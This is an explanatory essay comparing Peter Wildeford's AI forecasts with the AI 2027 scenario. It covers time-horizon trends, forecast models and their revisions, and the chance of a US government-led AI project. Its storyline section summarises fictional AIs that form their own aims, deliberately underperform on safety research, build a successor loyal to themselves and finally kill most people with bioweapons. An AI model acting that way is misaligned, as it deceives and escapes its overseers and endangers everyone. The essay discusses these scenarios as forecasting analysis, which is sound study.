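# Peter Wildeford's response to the AI 2027 scenario

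## What AI 2027 predicted, and who Peter Wildeford is

*AI 2027* is a scenario, told in dated episodes, of how artificial intelligence might develop between 2025 and about 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it on 3 April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. In the story, AI systems take over the work of AI research during 2027 and by the end of the year are far better than any person at every intellectual task. In the ending its authors thought more likely, the AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030. The scenario's readers outside the field included JD Vance, the US vice president, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

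Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy in Washington, agreed with AI 2027 that AI was on a steep and dangerous path but expected the decisive steps to come later. The size of the disagreement depends a good deal on what AI 2027 claimed about the year 2027, which was less than its title suggests.

### The storyline

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that represents whichever firm is in the lead. Its rivals are three to nine months behind. In mid-2025, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) are clumsy and expensive. They can order a burrito or add up a spreadsheet, but they often get it wrong. Coding agents are more useful, and OpenBrain concentrates on them because AI that helps with AI research speeds up the development of better AI.

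Everything later in the plot comes out of that bet. The authors track it with a number they call the AI R&D progress multiplier. If OpenBrain makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week with AI help as it would in a week and a half without, the multiplier is 1.5. In *AI 2027* it rises like this:

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
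| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

By March, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. This only quadruples the pace of algorithmic progress, because writing code is just one part of research. Experiments still need computing power, and the AIs are still poor at "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth running. The multiplier rises sharply once they acquire that too. It applies only to algorithmic progress, which AI 2027 estimates is about half of AI progress, with the other half coming from more computing power. June's tenfold speed-up therefore makes AI progress as a whole roughly five times faster.

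Meanwhile, China pools its AI companies in mid-2026, and in February 2027 it steals Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The theft keeps China close behind the United States, and its closeness remains the argument against slowing down.

That argument is tested in the autumn. OpenBrain's training rewards success at tasks but rewards honesty only where somebody can check it, so Agent-4 develops its own aims and starts to undermine the research that might expose them. The evidence is circumstantial. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety work, as if they had been deliberately doing it badly. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*. A joint committee of company and government representatives then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story branches at that decision.

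In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 builds its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims instead of the company's. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027. During 2028 Agent-5 makes itself indispensable to officials while robots build factories that build more robots. In 2029 the United States and China agree to replace their rival AIs with one jointly designed system, but both AIs were already working against their makers, and the new one inherits the aims of both. By mid-2030 people are in its way, so it releases biological weapons.

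In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI and humans stay in control. Lifland acknowledged in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this branch needs luck. OpenBrain has only a few months to spare and cannot test its fixes properly, but they happen to work. The authors had tried to write a version in which a longer pause solved the problem more securely, but could not make the geopolitics believable. Alexander said at launch that even if the AIs turn out well, power by default gathers in the hands of a few technology magnates and members of the US executive branch.

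### A most likely year is not a median

AI 2027 was meant as a forecast, with predictive accuracy as its stated goal, and it drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its predictions up to the end of 2026 mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI starts to speed up AI research, and the predictions are less certain. In the story, AI takes about a year to go from being a decent AI research engineer to being better than all humans at everything, but the authors thought this could plausibly happen five times slower or five times faster. They also considered many of the individual details unlikely. Lifland told AXRP that the particular goals they gave the AIs had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

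When drafting began in early 2024, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median, the year by which he gave a 50% chance that the AI in the scenario would arrive. By February 2025 his median had moved to 2028, but the story was nearly finished. In his launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal (single most likely) year and because changing it would be annoying. The rest of the team, including Alexander, had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested that readers take the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". One of the co-authors, commenting later under the forum post *My AI predictions for 2027*, gave the same figure for their own view at the time, meaning they saw about a one in five chance of things going this fast or faster.

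A person can call 2027 the most likely year for an event and still think it will probably not have happened by the end of 2029. The invented forecast below shows how.

| Year of arrival | Chance in that year | Chance by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 15% | 20% |
| 2028 | 12% | 32% |
| 2029 | 10% | 42% |
| 2030 | 9% | 51% |
| 2031–2035 | 26% (at most 8% in any one year) | 77% |
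| After 2035, or never | 23% | 100% |

No year is more likely than 2027, so 2027 is the mode. The cumulative probability first passes 50% in 2030, so 2030 is the median. There is only a 20% chance that a scenario set in 2027 proves accurate or too slow.

The gap exists because the distribution has a long tail on the late side. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, argues for such a tail on the grounds that surprises can delay AI by more than they can hasten it. A hardware breakthrough might speed AI up somewhat, but firm regulation or the collapse of civilisation would delay it by far more. A story with no surprises therefore has AI arriving early. MIRI put the most likely single story of humans losing control at the end of 2027 and the median story around 2030 or 2031.

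Many readers missed the distinction between mode and median. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticized *The Guardian* and other papers for comparing the old most likely year with newer medians, which makes the change in forecast look bigger than it was. The complaint is fair, but AI Futures Project contributed to the confusion. It conceded in the same post that it had not reported its old medians very prominently, and the note in the scenario's foreword that distinguishes mode from median dates only from November 2025.

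### The milestones, and why their dates do not line up

Predicted dates for AI are hard to interpret without a definition of the kind of AI involved. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, though forecasters define it differently. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), one of the scenario's supporting papers, defines the narrower idea of a superhuman coder. To meet the definition, a company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent must on average finish the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. Those tasks include carrying out experiments but not thinking them up. In the scenario, OpenBrain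 reaches this point in March 2027, nine months before superintelligence.

These were the medians in April 2025, with the range each forecaster thought 80% likely where Lifland and Jurkovic give one:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 | |
| Lifland | AGI | 2031 | |
| Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Nikola Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
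| Three forecasters at the firm FutureSearch | Superhuman coder | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for AGI, the only milestone for which the table has both, were three years apart. Someone comparing Kokotajlo's 2028 with Lifland's 2030 would think the gap was two years. The FutureSearch forecasters made a similar point in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, where they noted that superhuman coding is not AGI, so their date needs to be compared carefully with other people's AGI dates. Even Lifland, when asked in 2026 about Kokotajlo's original 2027 median, hesitated over whether it had been for AGI or superintelligence.

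The superhuman coder forecast is about what a leading company has internally, which may be months ahead of anything on sale, and it assumes no war, pandemic or deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Project has since changed its coding milestone. It now forecasts an Automated Coder, reached when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. A reply under the forum copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* calls this "a somewhat weaker milestone", so a new date for the Automated Coder is not a revision of the old superhuman coder date.

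The time horizon, by contrast, measures the AI of today. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, gives an AI tasks and measures each task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it. The time horizon is the task length at which the AI's success rate falls to a chosen level, usually 50%. An AI's 50% horizon is longer than its 80% horizon because its success rate falls as tasks get longer. In spring 2025, the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

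Forecasters watch the doubling time, the number of months the horizon takes to double. In METR's data, it was about seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about four from 2024 on. In the scenario, AIs can handle software tasks that would take a person several years, at 80% reliability, by March 2027, which requires the doubling time to keep shrinking. An AI with a long horizon on tidy test tasks may also still be unable to do an engineer's job, and Lifland and Jurkovic were very unsure how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's central guess was ten years of human work, with a range from one month to 1,200 years.

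### Peter Wildeford

Wildeford came to AI policy from data work and forecasting. According to MATS's *Peter Wildeford*, a mentor page from a training programme for AI safety researchers, he spent five years as a data scientist and software engineer and then co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In December 2025, AI:AM's *Peter Wildeford* still listed him under the institute's name, as a guest on a review of the year in AI. In 2026 he was head of policy at the AI Policy Network, which seeks bipartisan support for policies to prepare the United States for superintelligence. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote AI 2027, had earlier been a fellow at Wildeford's institute.

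Wildeford is in the top 20 on Metaculus, a website where people put probabilities on future events and build up a public record, and MATS says he has placed highly in several tournaments. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write AI 2027, have similar credentials. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In a 2021 scenario, Kokotajlo correctly predicted chain-of-thought reasoning and American limits on chip exports, though he also expected a wave of AI propaganda that did not come. These records don't settle who is right about superintelligence, because forecasters earn their rankings mostly on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and skill at those questions carries over only partly to a technology without precedent.

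Wildeford and the AI Futures Project also both have policies to promote. Wildeford works in advocacy, and Axios reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project followed its scenario with a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Wildeford's own predicted dates are scattered across a newsletter, forum comments and short social media posts.

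## Spring 2025: Wildeford's forecast beside the scenario's

In April 2025 Wildeford's *Forecaster reacts* (2025) discussed METR's paper on time horizons, one of the main pieces of evidence behind AI 2027. Readers of the programmers' forum Hacker News were discussing the post by 22 April, less than three weeks after the scenario came out. The post is not a review of AI 2027, and the AI Futures Project's round-up of reactions, published a few weeks after the launch, doesn't mention Wildeford. But the post's argument matters a good deal for the scenario, in which AI learns to code first and everything else follows from that.

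Wildeford guessed that progress in software engineering overstates progress towards AGI. Automated tests quickly show whether code works, so a model can improve through many rounds of trial and error. Most other work is messier and gives little feedback, and AI struggles with it. If he is right, extrapolating from a chart of software tasks will give a date for AGI that is too early. Bayesian Investor's *AI 2027 Thoughts* (2025), a fairly sympathetic review of the scenario, recommended Wildeford's post as a good analysis of why METR's trend might not give a reliable forecast.

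### What METR measured

METR's tasks were mostly software tasks. The models' 50% time horizons grew roughly exponentially with release date, doubling about every seven months. The evidence for faster doubling since 2024 came from only a few models. METR also looked at SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of real programming problems for which people had estimated human completion times instead of measuring them, and found a doubling time of under three months.

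A forecaster therefore had to choose between the two trends. The fast trend implied a date of 2027 for AI that could do tasks that take a person a month, and the slow trend implied 2029 or 2030.

The human times are also imperfect, because the people METR timed were competent but weren't top experts and didn't know the tasks beforehand. A leading engineer working on familiar code would finish sooner, so the same AI would have a shorter horizon when measured against that engineer. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), later complained that many people overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't fully support. The horizon measures how much human labour an AI can replace, though some took it to be the length of time an AI can work on its own. The AI may need far less time than the person did.

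Many readers assumed that AI 2027 rested on METR's task-length paper. The forum post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* criticized the scenario on that basis, and its author added a correction after two or so of the scenario's authors objected. The scenario's authors had nearly finished writing when METR published its graph, so it can't have been the source of their dates. But the forecast they published to support those dates relies heavily on the graph. One of its two models extends METR's trend directly, and the other uses the trend to estimate its largest component.

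### The scenario's two models

Both models forecast the arrival of the superhuman coder, the scenario's first milestone on the way to superintelligence. In the simpler one, Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and asked how long the horizon would have to be before an AI could do all the coding at a leading AI company. Jurkovic's central guess was a month and a half of work, and Lifland's was ten years. Lifland's figure already includes an adjustment of the kind Wildeford had in mind. He estimated that six months would be enough if the horizon were measured on real work, with top experts setting the human times, and raised this to ten years to account for METR's tasks and its way of timing people.

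They then needed a speed. Weighing the long trend against the recent one, they settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% range from 2.5 to 9. They also had to decide whether the speed would change:

| How the doubling time changes | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same (exponential) | 45% | 50% |
| Shrinks by 10% with each doubling (superexponential) | 45% | 40% |
| Grows by 10% with each doubling (subexponential) | 10% | 10% |

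Finally, they added about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough to count as a superhuman coder, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models internally than the ones they sell.

Getting from 15 minutes to Lifland's ten years takes a little over 16 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, they take about six years and end in 2031. If each doubling is 10% quicker than the last, they take about three years and end in spring 2028. The median from Lifland's simulation was August 2027, earlier than either, largely because the simulation also included AI speeding up AI research.

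Lifland put more weight on the second model, "benchmarks and gaps". It begins with RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research engineering tasks. The median person given eight hours scored 0.66, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the best. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the best human would average about 1.5. They projected from a fitted curve that AI would reach that score in 2026.

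An AI with that score would still fall short of a real engineer, so the forecasters listed the abilities it would lack and guessed how long AI companies would need to develop each one. The medians below are in months of progress at 2024's pace.

| What the AI still lacks | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handling large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
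| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Running several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills particular to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Low cost and high speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The feedback row covers much the same difficulty that Wildeford raised, though only for the coding involved in AI research. Lifland expected that an AI able to manage long projects with clear tests would soon cope with vaguer ones. But Lifland admitted to being repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improved on easily checked tasks and by how little difference this made in the real world. The 80% range for the six-month estimate runs from 0.8 to 45 months.

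METR had split its tasks into messier and tidier ones, which gave Jurkovic some data. On tasks of under an hour, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of the messier ones in February 2025, 15 months after a version of GPT-4 passed that rate on the tidier ones. On tasks of more than an hour, the lag was seven months. In the written reasoning, Jurkovic starts from a gap of 12 to 24 months and halves it, because an AI that can handle very long tasks should already have closed part of the gap. That leaves 6 to 12 months, but the median in the table is three months.

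The professional forecasters at FutureSearch were much less hopeful. They pointed out that AI agents on RE-Bench had checked their score at least 25 times an hour, while human experts checked theirs 3.4 times. An agent that depends so heavily on a running score may do badly without one. FutureSearch expected AI to learn longer tasks sooner than Lifland and Jurkovic did, but its median for the superhuman coder from this model was 2032, compared with the end of 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. So a forecaster could accept AI 2027's method, and even be optimistic about time horizons, but still predict a date years later by giving more weight to the difficulty of messy work.

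### Does coding pull everything else along?

A Hacker News commenter replying to *Forecaster reacts* thought Wildeford had missed the point of the forecasts. Forecasters, the commenter said, care about software engineering because it affects the pace of AI research, and it doesn't have to be a good measure of AGI. On this view, whether an AI can make sense of a child's drawing has little bearing on the timeline.

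This is a fair account of how AI 2027 works. In the second model, Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times faster, and Jurkovic guessed 5.5 times. Part of the speed-up comes before that coder exists, while AI is still improving, so each month in the table takes less than a calendar month. If coding is unusually easy to train, as Wildeford thought, the first milestone might even come sooner.

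The later milestones may not come quickly. Steve Newman, whose criticism the AI Futures Project included in its round-up, argued that AI research has many parts and that any part AI can't speed up will hold back the rest. The project endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that once AIs are better than the best human researchers, they can do whatever the humans did, and the bottleneck to worry about is computing power for experiments. Greenblatt granted that Newman's point applies to the speed-up from superhuman coders, but doubted that it would change the result much.

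Greenblatt's reply is convincing about AIs that already surpass researchers at everything. Wildeford's doubt is about the earlier stage, when an AI can write excellent code but may still be poor at work nobody can score automatically, such as choosing which experiments to run. Bayesian Investor expected the step from superhuman coder to superintelligence to take about three years instead of the scenario's one, and gave Newman's argument as one reason.

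### The curve that runs to infinity

Critics of the timelines forecast concentrated on its superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes 10% less, then *n* doublings take

*T* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

The total time never exceeds 10*T*, however large *n* gets. With *T* at 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, and the time horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. Neither the starting horizon nor the target affects that date.

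Peter Johnson, a reader who experimented with the code, cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation still had superhuman coders most likely to arrive in 2026, with a median of 2035. In the AI Futures Project's summary, the complaint was that even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. The group conceded that its implementation of the curve was "quick-and-dirty" and that it should have made clearer how much depended on the curve. But it said the curve shouldn't be applied to such a weak system, because the reasons for expecting acceleration only hold for AIs that already have some general skill at carrying out tasks. It also pointed to the second model, which depends less on the curve.

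That answers the point about nanoseconds, but the case for the curve was still weak. Lifland and Jurkovic had cited the faster doubling since 2024. Critics replied that this could be a one-off gain from training models to act as agents, or a move to a faster but steady pace. The forecasters had also argued that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks is a smaller step than going from one day to two. Critics doubted that this would carry over to AI, which learns from examples and has far fewer examples of long projects. The forecasters had also cited the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it, but if anything this makes progress look faster than it is, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

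A better argument for some kind of acceleration is that an AI with all of a skilled person's abilities could do a task of any length that people can do. Its time horizon would then be infinite, which steady doubling never reaches. METR's researchers accepted this argument and discussed it in a paragraph of their paper. They didn't forecast from it because, without relying heavily on prior beliefs, they couldn't tell whether each doubling should be 10% faster or 20%. The data available in spring 2025 weren't enough to choose between two superexponential curves that one critic drew. Both fitted METR's data closely, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other only a few months.

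Anyone who dates AGI from METR's trend faces the same problem, even if they get a late date, because a constant doubling time is also an assumption about the curve. A second commenter on Wildeford's post raised the opposite possibility, that growth could later level off, since an exponential looks very much like the lower half of an S-curve. Even if everyone agreed on the curve, Wildeford's objection to relying on software tasks would still apply, because they would have to estimate how far AI's other abilities lag behind its coding.

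On 7 May 2025, Lifland published a revision and credited Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all of the changes. Superexponential growth now became more likely as the horizon lengthened, instead of having a fixed chance from the start, and the 10% rate was no longer certain. The biggest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which alone delayed the superhuman coder by 13 months in the first model and 8 in the second. Lifland's medians moved as follows:

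| Model | April 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | August 2027 | February 2029 |
| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 | March 2030 |

In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed another error. Their code had overstated how much AI would speed up research on the way to the superhuman coder. In their example, the multiplier halfway there should have been 1.87 but came out as 3.06. The bug had shifted the median by about nine months.

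A few of the May changes on their own made the forecast slightly earlier, but together the revision and the bug fix made it later, which brought it closer to the view that 2027 was too soon. They don't show that Wildeford's reason was right, because the May changes were mainly about how research effort turns into progress, while Wildeford's point was about which abilities are easy to train.

### How much the assumptions matter

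The calculation below is an illustration, not Wildeford's model or AI 2027's. Suppose the best AI had a time horizon of one hour in March 2025. A horizon of 167 hours, about a month of work, is then about 7.4 doublings away. Those doublings take 52 months at seven months each, or 30 months at four months each. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less than the one before (3.6 months, then 3.2, and so on), they take 22 months. The table adds two harder targets, a year of work and ten years.

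| Doubling time | 167 hours | 2,000 hours | 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always seven months | Mid-2029 | 2031 | Mid-2033 |
| Always four months | September 2027 | Late 2028 | End of 2029 |
| Four months, then 10% less each time | Start of 2027 | Mid-2027 | Autumn 2027 |

Assuming a doubling time of four months instead of seven brings the one-month target forward by almost two years, and METR's data gave some support to both. The choice of curve affects how much the target matters. With a constant seven-month doubling time, raising the target from a month of work to ten years delays the date by four years, but on the superexponential curve the delay is less than ten months.

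This explains how Lifland could set a target as demanding as ten years and still get a median of 2027 from the first model. A forecaster who expects superexponential growth can agree with Wildeford that software tests overstate AI's abilities, and raise the target a hundredfold to compensate, with little change to the forecast date. The same increase would delay the date by years for a forecaster who expects steady doubling.

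The horizon covers only software tasks, so none of the dates in the table is a date for AGI. If AI's other abilities trail its coding by several years, AGI will come several years after those dates, unless automated coding speeds up research enough to close the gap. AI 2027 says it probably would. Wildeford gives a reason to expect the lag, but his argument doesn't establish how long it would last once AI was doing much of the research.

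## Autumn 2025: rejecting 2027 while accepting the trend and the danger

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, some prominent people took it as evidence that AGI was far off. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". In the *New York Times*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, called the chances of AGI by 2027 remote. In *GPT-5*, a newsletter post from the same month, Wildeford described the model as "a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people". He thought OpenAI had built it mainly for everyday users, who provide the revenue.

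METR's measurements fit that description. A commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* listed 50% time horizons of 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April, and 137 minutes for GPT-5. These figures imply a doubling every six or seven months, close to METR's long-run trend and slower than the pace since 2024. Progress was continuing, but without the acceleration that AI 2027 required.

### "We're not getting AGI in 2027"

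In early September, Marcus posted that anyone who thought AGI was imminent was as wrong as anyone who thought it impossible. Wildeford asked what Marcus would make of someone who thought it was 4 to 15 years away. Marcus replied that they might agree on 8 to 15, but that four years seemed "awfully unlikely". They differed over whether AGI might come around the end of the decade. Neither was defending 2027, since four years from that exchange is autumn 2029.

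In a 15 October post, Wildeford wrote, "We're not getting AGI in 2027," and added that the people who saw progress halting were also wrong.

Wildeford didn't name AI 2027 in the post, though anyone who followed the subject would have thought of it. The sentence contradicts the scenario less than it seems to. In April, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, so both could have taken Wildeford's side of an even-odds bet without changing their forecasts.

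They did disagree about how small the chance was. One of the scenario's co-authors had put the chance of events moving at least as fast as in the story at about one in five. Wildeford's flat wording suggests a much lower figure, but it can't mean zero. Earlier in the year, in a forum discussion of a critique of AI 2027's timelines, he had described a forecast derived from METR's paper, with a median of 2030 and much less weight on 2027. A forecaster with that median would normally give 2027 at least a few per cent.

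Short posts are also an unreliable source of exact probabilities. On the forum LessWrong, where Wildeford's comments appear under the name Peter Hurford, he withdrew a prediction that OpenAI's planned 10-gigawatt computing cluster would be running around 2027–2028, explaining that he had been confused and had spoken too quickly on Twitter.

Suppose, for illustration, that Wildeford's real probability of AGI by the end of 2027 was 5% and AI 2027's was 20%. Wildeford then gave a 95% chance to 2027 ending without AGI, and AI 2027 gave it 80%. If that happens, a reader who had trusted them equally should trust Wildeford slightly more, by about 54 to 46. If AGI does arrive, the same reader should favour AI 2027 by four to one. A 2027 without AGI would therefore be only a weak reason to trust AI 2027 less.

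### Two forecasts that can be checked

On 7 October, Wildeford had predicted more precisely that METR would find a time horizon of 2 to 4 hours for Claude 4.5. METR's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 4.5 model then on sale, was 1 hour 53 minutes, seven minutes below his range.

METR's measurements aren't precise enough for the seven-minute miss to matter much, but its direction is more informative. The middle of Wildeford's range, counting in doublings, is about 2 hours 50 minutes. Sonnet 4.5 fell a little over half a doubling short of that, which is two to four months of progress at the speeds METR had measured. So although Wildeford thought 2027 was too early for AGI, he slightly overestimated the next model here.

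The name "Claude 4.5" is somewhat ambiguous, because Anthropic released a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November. Wildeford probably meant Sonnet, since Opus 4.5 wasn't out when he made the forecast. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with the METR researcher David Rein, gives Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours 50 minutes, which is above Wildeford's range. Two models with the same version number, released about two months apart, thus fell below and above a range whose top was twice its bottom, so a single result is a poor test of anyone's view of the trend.

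The longer record supports the second half of Wildeford's October post, because growth in time horizons did not halt. By January 2026, METR estimated that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since its paper, doubling roughly every three and a half months.

Wildeford made his other numerical forecast on 2 November, when he called the companies' aim of automating science within three years too aggressive and gave a 90% interval of 4 to 20 years. Counting from that day, the companies' deadline is November 2028 and his interval runs from November 2029 to November 2045. If he put equal probability on each side of the interval, he gave a 5% chance of automation before November 2029 and a lower chance of it by the companies' deadline.

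How much lower depends on the shape of the forecast, which the two endpoints don't determine. The table assumes a lognormal curve, a common choice for waiting times, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve. Only the 5% and 95% rows come from Wildeford's interval.

| Date | Chance that AI has automated science by then |
|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 0.2% |
| November 2028 (the companies' three years) | 1% |
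| November 2029 | 5% |
| End of 2030 | 13% |
| October 2034 | 50% |
| November 2045 | 95% |

A curve with more weight at the extremes would give the early dates a better chance, though never more than 5% before November 2029.

These dates are for automating science, which is a different milestone from AGI or AI 2027's superhuman coder. An AI could take over the coding at an AI company long before it could run a biology laboratory. In the scenario, though, superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder, so automated science would also have to come soon after. The scenario has AI surpassing people at every intellectual task by December 2027, which places it in the first row or two of the table. Lifland's median of 2031 for AGI falls well inside Wildeford's interval.

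The interval is harder to reconcile with Wildeford's earlier median of 2030, because the middle of the forecast on the curve above comes more than three years later. He may have moved his dates back since the spring, or he may have thought that automating all of science was harder than the target he had in mind then.

Small probabilities for fast progress also warrant caution, even when they come from people with excellent records. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy on past questions, whether an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. They gave it a 2.3% chance, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems did it in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Wildeford's 5% could be too low for the same reason, but one surprise doesn't show that it is.

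### Agreement about the danger

Wildeford was still worried about superintelligence. In September 2025 he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, under the title "If We Build AI Superintelligence, Do We All Die?" Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would pursue its own aims and that humans would probably not survive. In their view, it could kill people without hating them, because they were in its way or made of useful material. Since nobody could correct the mistake afterwards, they want the world to stop before anyone builds one.

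According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a survey of the book's reviews, Wildeford thought the book's central claims were overconfident and warned about the costs of shutting down AI development. But he also called the book "a much-needed missing piece". He wrote that he was very optimistic about the future AGI could create, but that anyone who wasn't "at least a little 'doomer' about this" had failed to understand it. He worried that the world hadn't yet built up enough paranoia to survive.

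That position has much in common with AI 2027. The scenario's race ending describes much the same catastrophe as the book, but AI 2027 also includes an ending in which humans keep control. Wildeford likewise took the danger seriously without treating it as certain. The parallel is an inference from the two works, since he was reviewing the book rather than AI 2027. It is also limited, because someone can fear losing control of AI without accepting the particular route in AI 2027.

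Wildeford also argued that AI is not a normal technology. The phrase is associated with an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because firms and institutions adopt new tools slowly. On their view, societies have time to adapt and can manage the risks mostly by familiar means. AI 2027 describes nearly the opposite, with only months to react. By rejecting the label, Wildeford sided with AI 2027 on this larger question, though again the comparison isn't his. Rejecting the label doesn't commit him to the scenario's timeline, since AI could be unlike earlier technologies and still take ten years.

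A few extra years could matter a great deal to somebody who, like Wildeford, works on policy, but some people find disputes about dates beside the point when the danger is this large. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Aella, who joked that critics of Yudkowsky and Soares are like scientists who accept that an asteroid is heading for Earth but complain that it is 20% slower than advertised. The joke would also apply to much of the argument over AI 2027, though a slower asteroid leaves more time to build something that can deflect it.

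Wildeford seems to have been gloomier than the scenario on one point. In an undated comment under the Hurford name, he responded to the idea that the leading AI company might use much of its lead to deal with misalignment, meaning AI that has developed the wrong aims. He suggested the problem was that the leading company had "~0 lead". The scenario's slowdown ending depends on OpenBrain having a few months to spare. A company with no lead couldn't slow down without being overtaken, unless its competitors slowed down too. Mowshowitz passes on a similar argument, which does mention AI 2027, that several equally powerful AIs make the situation more dangerous because competition leaves less room for error and less to invest in safety.

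### Would the government take over?

In November, Wildeford published "Should the US do a Manhattan Project for AGI?", which included an estimate of 34%. The figure probably comes from *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, a forecasting study by Anderson-Samways and Delaney from the institute Wildeford co-founded. Six professional forecasters and five US AI policy experts took part in the study's three-hour workshop. On average, they gave a 34% chance that a US government-led project would build and acquire the first AI able to make AI research ten times faster. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%.

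This is a prediction of what the government will do, not what it should do, which is the question in Wildeford's title. It also assumes that such an AI is first developed in the United States by 2035 and does not estimate how likely that is. The participants were very unsure, with an average 90% interval from 11% to 61%.

The threshold happens to be almost identical to one in AI 2027. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* defines it as the point at which a research team with the AI would get as much done in one week as a team without it would in ten. Like the scenario's progress multiplier, the definition includes better algorithms but not growth in computing power. In the scenario, OpenBrain passes this mark in June 2027.

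However, OpenBrain probably wouldn't count as a government-led project. A project qualifies only if the government decides whether and when development starts and stops, and also acquires the finished model to use as it sees fit. A daily report to the White House with a power to halt training would not be enough. In the scenario, the joint committee decides in October whether to keep using Agent-4, four months after a private company reached the tenfold mark. AI 2027 is therefore closer to the 66% of cases in which the government doesn't lead, even though officials become central to the story.

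Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite the scenario as a prediction that by 2027 the government would be in close partnership with the leading company and would control key decisions about training and deployment. They did not match their threshold to OpenBrain's multiplier, and neither did Wildeford.

The workshop's 34% was mostly made up of arrangements that would keep private companies involved:

| How the government might lead | Chance |
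|---|---|
| A consortium of laboratories | 14% |
| A single private contractor | 9% |
| A government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalising a company partway through | 4% |
| Legally compelling a company | 3% |

History was only a loose guide for the participants. Of the past American innovations they looked at, the government had led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the AI developments. Discussion barely changed the participants' estimates.

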